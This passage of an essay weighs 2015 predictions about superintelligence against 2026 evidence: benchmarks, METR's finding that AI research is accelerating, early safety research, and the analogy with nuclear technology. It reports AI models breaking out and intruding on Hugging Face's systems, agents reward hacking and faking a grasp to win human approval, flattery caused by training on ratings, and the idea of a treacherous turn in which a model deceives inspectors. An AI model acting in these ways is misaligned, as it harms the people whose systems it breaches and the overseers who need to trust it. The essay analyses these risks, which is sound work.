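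The bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) looked at data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use their models. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), Naam put the real horizon at an 80% success rate at about nine minutes inside Google and sixteen inside OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 41 times as high for Google and 33 times as high for OpenAI. Part of the gap may arise because employees' requests can be unclear or even impossible, an objection Naam discusses himself. But unclear requests are a large part of most jobs, and OpenAI has said that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

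The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents projects that clients paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. People compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced thirteen months later in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), scored 41.3%, about twice as high as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

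That is a large change in a year, but a client would still have been worse off with the machine on most projects. Freelance projects also come with a brief and the necessary files, while an employee often has to work out what the job is. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

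The third piece of evidence is a single result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs the next day, and it passed.

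Unlike a high benchmark score, the proof can't be explained by easy questions, because mathematicians had been trying for 167 years. But it shows the best that a model has done with an expert's help. Alpöge says in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) that he guided the search from a simpler setting and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. As far as anyone knows, neither would have found the proof alone.

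### Did machines pass straight through the human level?

If Musk and Gates were right at Boao, AI should have gone quickly from worse than people at most things to better at most things.

Progress in mathematics fits Bostrom's picture of a short human range fairly well. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Sixteen months later, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

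Elsewhere the same models still make mistakes that a child would notice. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four that test the same skill with small changes, and the researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people solved its original question. They also chose questions that some model had already got wrong.

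The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also tested consistency by measuring how often a model answered all four questions in a group correctly four times each, sixteen correct answers in all. The five models averaged 85.8% on that measure. Across all the models tested, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and giving a model more time to reason helped much less with these than with questions about text.

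The results don't show that people are better at this exam. An individual person got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below what the best models scored on a single try, and nobody tested whether people could get all sixteen right. The exam does show that the models make mistakes in odd places. A person who can contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis may well miscount some mugs out of boredom, but would count them correctly when asked to look again.

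Other visual tests show a real deficit. In July 2026 *An Exam for Active Observers* reported results on 85 problems that require looking around a picture step by step, for instance to count its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Newer models have come out since, but the best visual reasoning score on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a November test that includes GPT-6 Astra, is still only 50%. Before Astra was added, there were 62% of counting questions that all eight models failed on all three attempts.

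Models also lag where good work depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations that its researchers might use, but staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at such work too. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while the best models a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

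Part of the reason for this pattern is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around 2024, when companies released the first models trained to reason at length, but cautioned that it may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A count of coffee mugs is easy to check, though, so training can't be the whole explanation, and vision seems to be a separate weakness.

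Musk and Gates were therefore wrong, at least so far, to expect that the discovery of one algorithm would make machines better than people at everything. AI passed people at different skills in different years, and anyone paying attention could watch it happen. Gates was right, though probably not in the way he intended, that the builders might never notice the moment when a machine was only as good as a person. There is no such moment, because a model that is far above people in one subject and below them in another is never simply at the human level.

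This gives some support to Ng, who expected there to be time to see the danger coming. But it doesn't refute the idea of a fast takeoff, which concerns what happens after AI can do most intellectual work as well as people. The scores on freelance and office tasks suggest it can't yet. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median chance of 10% that superintelligence would follow within two years of the machine the survey described, and the most-cited authors gave 5%. Those estimates can't be tested yet, because that machine doesn't seem to exist.

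Uneven progress might even make the last stage more sudden. If an AI is bad at seeing and good at everything else, fixing its vision could turn it into a superintelligence in one step. And an AI that overtakes people at AI research could be dangerous even if it can't count mugs.

### When AI does the research

A machine that does AI research well can help build a better one, which can then do the research even better. Nobody at Boao could point to an example of this. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR look at its internal data to see how far this process had gone.

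METR concluded that AI abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's view that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration, and that no obstacle was in sight that would stop it from going further. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Many specialists had expected less. Greenblatt, the researcher whose uncertainty had struck Gates, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

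Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. It is strange that one of the more important facts about the future of AI is a company secret. Naam, who doubts the faster forecasts, called the redactions irresponsible.

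Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what would follow if the acceleration compounded, and got superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study, and she called this the naive extrapolation. Whether it is right depends on something that a single measurement of speed can't reveal. Suppose that AI's abilities take a time $T$ to double, and that each later doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before. If $r$ is less than 1, the total time for all the doublings is

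$$T+rT+r^2T+\dots=\frac{T}{1-r}.$$

If the first doubling takes twelve months and $r$ is one half, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and all of them fit into two years. In reality some physical limit would interfere, but perhaps not until the machines were far more capable than people. If $r$ is 1, there is one doubling a year indefinitely, which is fast but gives people time to react. If $r$ is more than 1, progress slows down.

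In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI would soon do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then explode. His main doubt was whether there would be enough computing power. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and a million artificial researchers would still have to share the same chips. He rejected the strictest version of this objection because Anthropic had already roughly doubled its pace without running short, but he thought a shortage could still appear later. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, and extra researchers would then have to wait for more data centres.

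The obvious way to find out is to wait and see whether the next doubling takes less time than the last. In the example where $r$ is one half, the second doubling would end after eighteen months, and all the remaining doublings would take another six months in total.

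## Could useful work on safety start early?

If AI is already speeding up AI research, people may have to rely on whatever safety methods exist when superintelligence arrives. In 2015 Ng thought that nobody could do useful work on such methods yet, and that waiting would do little harm. Other researchers started anyway, and their results can now be used to test his view.

### Settlers without air

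Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the leading textbook on AI, answered Ng in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in an article adapted from it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He argued that the right time to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work.

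Russell also thought Ng had chosen the wrong Mars analogy. Worrying about overpopulation on Mars sounds absurd partly because hardly anyone expects billions of people to move there, but people were already spending heavily to make AI more capable. Russell thought this was more like planning to move all of humanity to Mars without asking what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

In 2015, well-funded laboratories were trying to build human-level AI, whereas nobody was trying to overcrowd Mars, including Musk, who only wanted to get people there. Google owned DeepMind, whose founders openly aimed at general intelligence. Fortune (2015) named Google and Baidu, Ng's employer, as big spenders on AI research.

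Russell's examples are good replies to the claim that waiting does little harm, but weaker replies to the claim that nobody could do anything useful yet. Engineers know roughly what an asteroid is, and anyone planning a Mars settlement knows that people need oxygen. Ng complained that he had no comparable knowledge of a superintelligence.

### Three problems for any clever machine

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, addressed that complaint in 2015. He was more than 95% confident that people would eventually build human-level AI if they didn't destroy themselves first, that machines would later far exceed people, and that human survival would then depend on the machines' goals. He was only about 50% confident in the claims Ng rejected, which were that useful research was already possible and that it was better to start than to leave it to later researchers.

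His readers challenged him with an example about computer hacking. If Alan Turing had tried to prevent hacking in 1945, he might have advised people to lock their punch cards in a box, out of reach of German spies. They suggested that safety research in 2015 might later look just as silly.

Alexander admitted that it might. But he gave three examples of problems that he thought would affect almost any clever machine, whatever its design. A machine that learns from rewards may find a way to reward itself without doing the task, which researchers call wireheading. A machine that decides by multiplying probabilities and payoffs may obey anyone who promises it something enormous, however unlikely, as in Pascal's argument for believing in God. And a machine may follow instructions literally when people meant something else.

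Eleven years later, his choices have a mixed record, though a much better one than locking up the punch cards. Wireheading looks like the best of them. He remembered hearing of a program that had raised its own score to an absurdly high number, though he couldn't find the source. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had much the same fault and were far more capable. His worry about literal-mindedness has held up less well, because language models usually understand what people mean, though he had allowed for that possibility. The Pascal problem has hardly come up, perhaps because today's models don't choose by explicit calculation.

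One argument for waiting is that researchers would then have a real machine to study. David McAllester, an AI researcher who took the danger seriously, expected the early stages of general AI to be safe and to make an excellent test bed. Alexander answered with what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. While people can still switch a machine off, it can best reach almost any goal by cooperating with them. Once they can't, a harmful route may become the better one. The same machine could pass every early test without deceiving anyone and still become dangerous later. Early machines can reveal many faults, as the July break-in did, but passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one.

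McAllester's remarks appear in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, where Alexander listed prominent researchers who shared the concern. They included Russell, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The sceptics Alexander read wanted precautions too, so he did not think the field had split into two camps. LeCun called for ethics panels like those that biologists set up before genetic engineering became common. Horvitz told an interviewer that even a small chance of disaster justified some effort.

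Alexander concluded that both sides wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem and that neither wanted to ban AI research. Ng could almost have accepted that, since he didn't object to other people forming committees, but Musk could not, because at Boao he wanted far more effort spent on safety than on progress.

### What ten years of waiting costs

Lead time is the number of years between the start of work on a danger and the arrival of the danger. Some made-up figures show how it affects the risk. Suppose that safety research needs 15 years, and that superhuman AI will arrive in 12 years (a 10% chance), 20 years (20%) or 60 years (70%). If work starts in year $s$, needs $L$ years and AI arrives in year $A$, people are unready whenever

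$$A < s + L.$$

If safety work starts now, it finishes in year 15 and is too late only if AI arrives in year 12, so the chance of being unready is 10%. If it starts in ten years, it finishes in year 25 and is also too late if AI arrives in year 20, which raises the chance to 30%.

In this example, superhuman AI is probably sixty years off, and either starting date is early enough for that. Waiting is still riskier, entirely because of the less likely case that it arrives in year 20. A person can therefore think Ng was probably right that superhuman AI is far off and still want to start safety work early. Russell himself wrote in *Scientific American* in 2016 that there were probably decades in which to plan. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, argued in reply to Etzioni's survey that a risk more than 25 years away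 still deserves attention.

Now suppose Ng was right that nobody can work on the problem until the machines are close, and say that only the last five years before arrival are useful. The useful time is then the smaller of $A-s$ and 5. A project that needs 15 years has a 100% chance of being unready whether it starts early or late, so an early start only wastes money.

That supports Ng's advice, but it doesn't justify his calm. He can expect plenty of time only if he also assumes that the work will be quick once it becomes possible.

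| Assumption about the work | Unready if work starts now | Unready if work starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Needs 15 years, useful at any time | 10% | 30% |
| Needs 15 years, useful only in the last five | 100% | 100% |
| Needs 4 years, useful only in the last five | 0% | 10% |

If AI arrives in year 12, people who wait ten years have only two years left for safety work, however fast they go. They could avoid this by starting five years before AI arrives, but they would need some way to know when that is.

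A 2015 research project set out to model this choice. Its summary, in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, notes that only current researchers can prepare for an AI that arrives soon, while later researchers, who will probably be more numerous, can still prepare for one that arrives late. This is a reason to focus early work on AI that arrives soon, even if that is unlikely, and on machines that resemble existing ones.

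### What Musk's money paid for

In January 2015, two months before Boao, Musk gave the Future of Life Institute \$10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He did so after many leading researchers signed an open letter calling for such work, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). The institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and announced them that July.

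The Future of Life Institute awarded \$7.1 million in this round, according to its *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016). Up to \$6 million could come from Musk's \$10 million gift, and the institute kept the other \$4 million for whatever looked most promising later. The Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, added \$1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

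The awards varied widely. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions \$1.5 million for a research centre and \$136,000 for a study of autonomous weapons. Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, received \$49,310 for her project AI Impacts. With another small grant, that was enough to pay one part-time researcher until September 2016 (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*).

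These were small sums even for academic research, but the field was tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the yearly budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Bostrom's institute at about \$1 million each. Alexander complained that the boxer Floyd Mayweather had just earned ten times as much from one fight as anyone had ever spent on AI risk.

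Open Philanthropy reviewed the results after a year and a half. The teams had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or joined 87 workshops, but these counts don't show whether the work was useful. The reviewers thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were good enough that they might have funded them directly. They had little confidence in these judgements. They had also become more worried that some researchers were describing their existing work as safety research to get the money. The round had included rather little on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress.

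A new field also needs time to recruit people. Rahtz (2017) argued in *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?* that the number of safety researchers mattered less at that stage than how fast it grew, and that grants helped by making the subject respectable. If that is right, even a project with useless results might have been valuable for training someone who could do better work later. But this defence could excuse almost any research, so it is fairer to judge the early work by what it produced.

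### Experiments on ordinary machines

One of the grants supported Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley. He proposed to study systems that act as a human operator would have wanted, without asking the operator each time. The grant also supported him while he helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), one of the field's best-known papers. It was meant to list problems that researchers could test on the systems they already had. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had worked in Ng's laboratory at Baidu and helped judge the grant proposals.

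Amodei and his co-authors partly agreed with the critics. They thought that talk of superintelligence could become needlessly speculative, and that researchers could study accidents without it. They used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate five problems:

- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean (side effects).
- Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision (reward hacking).
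- It can't ask people about every object, but must still learn to throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It learns its habits in an office and then works in a factory, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

The paper also showed why some obvious solutions fail. To prevent side effects, a designer might penalise the robot for any change to the room since it started, but the robot would then try to stop other people from changing the room too. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Finding such mistakes on paper takes few resources and doesn't require a superintelligence.

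The original list of problems was incomplete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of them with real cases and looked for aspects of each that the original categories did not adequately address.

A year later, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind made progress on telling a machine what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave Bostrom's and Russell's worries about badly chosen goals as one reason for the work. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that rewards the machine, which is easy for a game with a score but hard for cooking an egg. Christiano and colleagues had the machine learn the formula from people instead.

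The machine tries something, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a total reward $R$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{person prefers } A \text{ to } B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}.$$

If both clips have the same reward, the chance that the person prefers $A$ is 50%. If $A$'s reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. The machine then practises to earn as much predicted reward as it can. The person compares some of the new clips, and the cycle repeats.

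With 700 human comparisons, the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks. It did less well on Atari games, and in one, Q\*bert, it never got past the first level with human feedback. It also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, though nobody knew how to write a formula that rewards a good one. This took 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that for an Atari game the method cost about \$25 in computing and \$36 in human labour at the minimum wage.

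The experiments also produced a small example of the danger that worried Christiano and colleagues. In one version, a program replaced the human judges. It preferred whichever clip scored higher and gave all its feedback at the start. In the game Pong, the machine sometimes learned that it should avoid losing points but not that it should score them, so it kept the ball going back and forth endlessly. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the machine learns.

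They did not claim to have invented the basic approach, which other researchers had tried on simpler systems several years earlier. They also built on work about inferring goals from behaviour, including a 2000 paper by Russell and Andrew Ng. Ng did not need to have superintelligence in mind when he wrote it. But he had helped start a line of research that others would use on the problem, fifteen years before he said he didn't know how to work on it.

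### Theory without a machine

MIRI worked on superintelligence more directly. In its grant proposal, it compared the task to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the mathematics of rockets in 1903, decades before anyone could reach space. MIRI wanted similar foundations for AI, including a simple mathematical model of a *corrigible* machine, one that does not resist when its programmers try to correct its goals.

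Another grant supported work on a problem that MIRI also studied, and the problem shows how abstract this research was. Suppose a machine will rewrite itself only if it can prove that the new version is safe. The new version will also rely on proofs, so the old one has to trust its reasoning. That means trusting that the proof system is consistent, because an inconsistent system could prove that any action is safe. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently powerful consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. The machine therefore cannot easily justify trusting a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

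This is an interesting puzzle, but the machines that companies later built don't prove theorems about their successors before they act. In 2015 the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, which won a grant in the same round, had already written in its proposal that such proofs needed unrealistic assumptions and so did not prove much. Amodei and colleagues noted in 2016 that MIRI had paid little attention to modern machine learning.

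MIRI's leaders eventually lost confidence too. In December 2020 they reported that research directions they began in 2017 had largely failed. At the start of 2024 the institute said that alignment research, including its own, was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it turned most of its attention to governments and the public. The 2017 programme differed from the 2015 one, and a proof can become useful long after its author abandons it. But so far this part of the record looks much like what Ng would have expected.

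### What the early work left behind

Today's alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, draw most heavily on the experiments. OpenAI adapted the 2017 method to language models by having people compare written answers instead of clips of a robot. It used the method first to train models to write better summaries, then to follow instructions, and later to train ChatGPT. Companies have since added other methods and often have AI models do much of the comparing, but they still commonly train a model on judgements of which answer is better.

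The theorists contributed concepts more than techniques. Researchers still use the word "corrigible", and worries about wireheading came before much of the practical work on reward hacking. Later work did benefit from these ideas, but only a little given the effort that went into them.

Ng was therefore wrong that nobody could do anything useful. The 2017 method relied on deep learning, so nobody could have produced it in 1990, but most of the ingredients existed when he spoke. The five-year assumption also fits this record poorly, because a method from 2017 is still in use nine years later and superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, has not arrived. But Ng can fairly reply that the useful work came from people who studied existing machines, and that nobody has shown it will work on a superintelligence.

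A more awkward objection is that learning from human preferences also made language models much better products, and ChatGPT's success drew money and companies into the race. In the example with invented figures, suppose an early start brings the 20-year arrival forward to year 14. The work still finishes in year 15, so the chance of being unready is 30%, the same as after ten years of waiting. Starting early therefore helps only if the work doesn't speed up AI enough to cancel the head start. Nobody knows how much safety research sped AI up, and companies had strong reasons to develop something similar anyway.

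One limit of these methods, visible from the start, is that they reward whatever people approve of, which may not be what is good for them. When OpenAI announced the 2017 results, it described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand instead moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to hold the object, and the people watching approved. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much, and said that training on users' ratings may have contributed.

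Better models make this harder, because people have to judge work they may not understand. Christiano and colleagues suspected that their method failed at Q\*bert partly because short clips of the game confused the people comparing them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed that people train AI assistants to help them judge, then use those assistants to train more capable ones, and so on. Each step depends on the previous assistants being trustworthy. A computer could check all 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but no program can check a business plan or a design for the next AI model that way. A person comparing two of those may simply prefer the one that looks better.

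## Is AI like nuclear technology?

Musk rejected the Mars analogy at Boao because it implied that people would have time to respond. He compared AI to nuclear research instead. That comparison depends on his claims that releasing the energy is easier than containing it, that AI could have an accident like a meltdown, and that the same research can lead to a weapon. He later called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

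### Rutherford and Szilard

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a speech about experiments in which his students had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. He said that anyone who hoped to get power this way was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Berlin to London, read about the speech in *The Times* on 12 September. It annoyed him and led him to think of the nuclear chain reaction the same day. If an atom hit by a neutron gave off energy and more neutrons, those neutrons could hit other atoms, and the process would keep itself going.

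Rutherford was right that the method he was describing used far more energy than it produced, and Ng was similarly right about supervised learning in 2015. But an accurate account of current methods is poor evidence about what somebody will think of next.

People remember Rutherford's remark because it was wrong, but plenty of dismissals turn out to be right. Physicists have been hoping for fusion power since the 1950s, and those who doubted it was close have been right so far. Szilard didn't have a working design either. He wanted to test every known element to find one that would sustain a chain reaction, but he couldn't get the \$8,000 he thought it would cost. The idea became practical when German chemists discovered the fission of uranium at the end of 1938.

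Szilard's actions in the meantime are better evidence against Ng. He patented the chain reaction and in 1936 assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. This was more than six years before the first reactor, so he was guarding against a danger that nobody yet knew how to create.

Szilard's later efforts are less encouraging. In 1939 he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, so he drafted a warning to President Roosevelt. Albert Einstein signed it, and it led to the American bomb programme. The German programme made little progress, and by 1945 Szilard was petitioning President Truman to demonstrate the bomb without dropping it on civilians. Like Musk with OpenAI, he had tried to stop a dangerous rival from developing a technology first and had helped to create the danger he feared.

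### Release and containment in 1942

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago. Whether such a pile works depends on $k$, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If $N_0$ atoms split at the start, the number splitting after $n$ generations is

$$N_n = N_0\,k^n.$$

Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows.

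Getting $k$ above 1 was very difficult. Fermi's first large pile, in 1941, reached only 0.87, and an improved one reached 0.918. Impurities in the graphite, especially boron, absorbed neutrons. German physicists did not allow for the impurities and decided that graphite wouldn't work. The Americans persuaded manufacturers to make purer graphite, and then needed several hundred tons of it.

Stopping the reaction was comparatively easy because cadmium absorbs neutrons, and a wooden strip covered in it made a good control rod. According to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, one man moved a rod by hand, and another rod would drop in automatically if the reaction grew too strong. A third hung from a rope, which a man with an axe was ready to cut. Because nobody had done this before, three more men stood above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium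 solution, according to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*. In the morning the automatic rod shut the pile down because its limit was set too low, and Fermi called a break for lunch. The pile worked that afternoon, at about half a watt.

Physics also helped, because a small fraction of neutrons come out seconds after fission rather than immediately. Suppose $k$ is 1.001. If a generation lasts a thousandth of a second, the power grows by a factor of 2.7 in one second. But if the reaction needs the late neutrons to keep going, an average generation lasts closer to a tenth of a second, and the power grows by only about 1% in one second, which leaves an operator time to push in a control rod.

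Musk's claim that releasing nuclear energy is easy and containing it is hard is therefore almost backwards for the first reactor. It fits later events better, such as the Chernobyl accident in 1986, where operators had switched off safety systems and the control rods were so badly designed that inserting them briefly made the reaction stronger. But the first reactor still supports Musk's advice, because Fermi's team built the controls along with it.

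The reactor's builders were less careful about getting permission. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, had planned to put the reactor in a forest outside the city, but labour disputes delayed construction there. He let Fermi build it at the university's sports ground instead, without asking the university's president. Compton later explained that the president would have had to say no, and that this would have been the wrong answer.

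The physicists also knew how close they were to a self-sustaining reaction. As the pile grew, Fermi used neutron counts to calculate a number that would fall to 1 when the pile reached that point. It was 390 at the 15th layer, 270 at the 25th and 149 at the 36th. He predicted that it would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, and the team stopped building after the 57th.

AI that improves AI could behave rather like a chain reaction, since it matters whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier. But nobody can measure how close superintelligence is, as Fermi could measure how close his reactor was to a self-sustaining reaction. METR could estimate the recent speed-up only roughly, even after seeing Anthropic's internal data. It is also unknown whether AI has an equivalent of the delayed neutrons that slow a reactor's chain reaction enough for people to control it. A shortage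 of computing power might slow AI progress in a similar way, but engineers can't rely on that delay in their designs without knowing that it will happen.

### Meltdowns and weapons

In a meltdown, a reactor's fuel gets so hot that it melts. This can happen even after the chain reaction has stopped, because the remaining radioactive material still gives off heat. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island melted about half of the reactor's core but released little radiation. Chernobyl was far worse, though people could still evacuate the area and cover the reactor.

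A meltdown is too mild a comparison for what Musk feared, because melted fuel, though it may be extremely dangerous, does not try to escape the building or learn from attempts to cool it. A meltdown is more like the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, which engineers could investigate and fix.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI accidents, leaving aside military AI, should be compared to nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build bombs but not power stations. A country that runs reactors carelessly suffers much of the harm itself, and accidents caused a public backlash that held the industry back. They expect careless uses of AI to be punished locally in the same way.

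This is plausible for a hospital that buys bad software. It is less convincing for the July escape, when models that nobody had yet adopted broke into the systems of a company that had not built them.

Musk's claim about weapons fits AI better than it fits nuclear energy. Power stations usually run on uranium in which 3 to 5% is the isotope that splits easily, while a bomb needs about 90%. Closing that gap takes an enrichment plant, which inspectors can look for. AI has no such gap, because a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software for the bank can also find it for a thief. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email, with no information available to it that shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They conclude that most of the defences have to be outside the model, in email filters for instance.

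### What makes AI harder or easier to control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the United Nations body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material into weapons. It starts by accounting for all the material in a country, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) explains, then uses seals, cameras and inspections to check the accounts. Stealing plutonium leaves less of it in the store, but a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place, so counting would not reveal the theft.

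Nuclear inspectors also know what to measure. A treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this case to show how nuclear agreements depend on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check. Researchers can't yet look inside a trained model and prove to everyone's satisfaction what it might do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes the same point about the IAEA, whose inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes. An "IAEA for AI" would need equivalent measurements to work.

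AI also differs from uranium because it can have goals. A machine making what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn would behave well only until the inspectors left. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that AI can help to detect it. They may be right about current models. A superintelligence would be a much harder case, because the inspectors would have to trust either their own judgement or another AI's.

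Finally, AI is useful to nearly every business, so restricting it costs the economy more than restricting nuclear technology does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training data so that the model can't take over AI research. But that would make the model worse at programming, which is one of the main things companies pay for.

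AI is probably harder to control than nuclear technology overall, though its hardware is easier to control than uranium in some ways. Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which very few companies can make. An inspector can also stop the chips by cutting their power, whereas plutonium can't be switched off and takes about 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity. These advantages all depend on AI needing a lot of hardware, and they shrink whenever somebody finds a way to train a model with less.

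### Gates's "so far so good"

Gates drew a more comforting lesson from nuclear history. Speaking at Stanford in March 2019, he said that few technologies had been "both promising and dangerous", and gave nuclear energy and nuclear weapons as examples. "So far so good," he added, according to The Stanford Daily's *Bill Gates, Gov. Gavin Newsom speak at unveiling* (2019). But he noted that governments had developed nuclear technology almost entirely alone, whereas AI was coming from companies and universities, and he thought governments were not paying it the same attention.

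Gates returned to the comparison in July 2023, while arguing that people had managed dangerous inventions before. Pringle quoted him as saying that the nonproliferation regime "has its faults" but had prevented the all-out nuclear war his generation feared. He still did not think the problem would solve itself, and in extracts on Slashdot he suggested a global body for AI.

The fact that there has been no nuclear war is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the chance of one had been 1% every year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The chance of reaching 2019 without a war would be

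$$0.99^{70}\approx 0.49.$$

A world that ran this risk would therefore have had about an even chance of looking safe when Gates spoke. The record rules out a very high yearly risk, but it can't show that people had the danger under control.

Gates also credited the nonproliferation regime, but deterrence may deserve part of that credit. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their bombs, and fear of retaliation probably did more than the regime to stop them from using them on each other. The regime's main purpose was to keep other countries from getting any. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that the two rivals cooperated because they saw a wave of new nuclear powers coming. Serious negotiations began in 1965 and led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. A fast AI takeoff would not allow that much time to negotiate.

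By August 2026, Gates was asking for a new international body modelled partly on nuclear inspections, so he had come to treat the comparison with nuclear technology as a reason to create one.

### Should governments treat chips like uranium?

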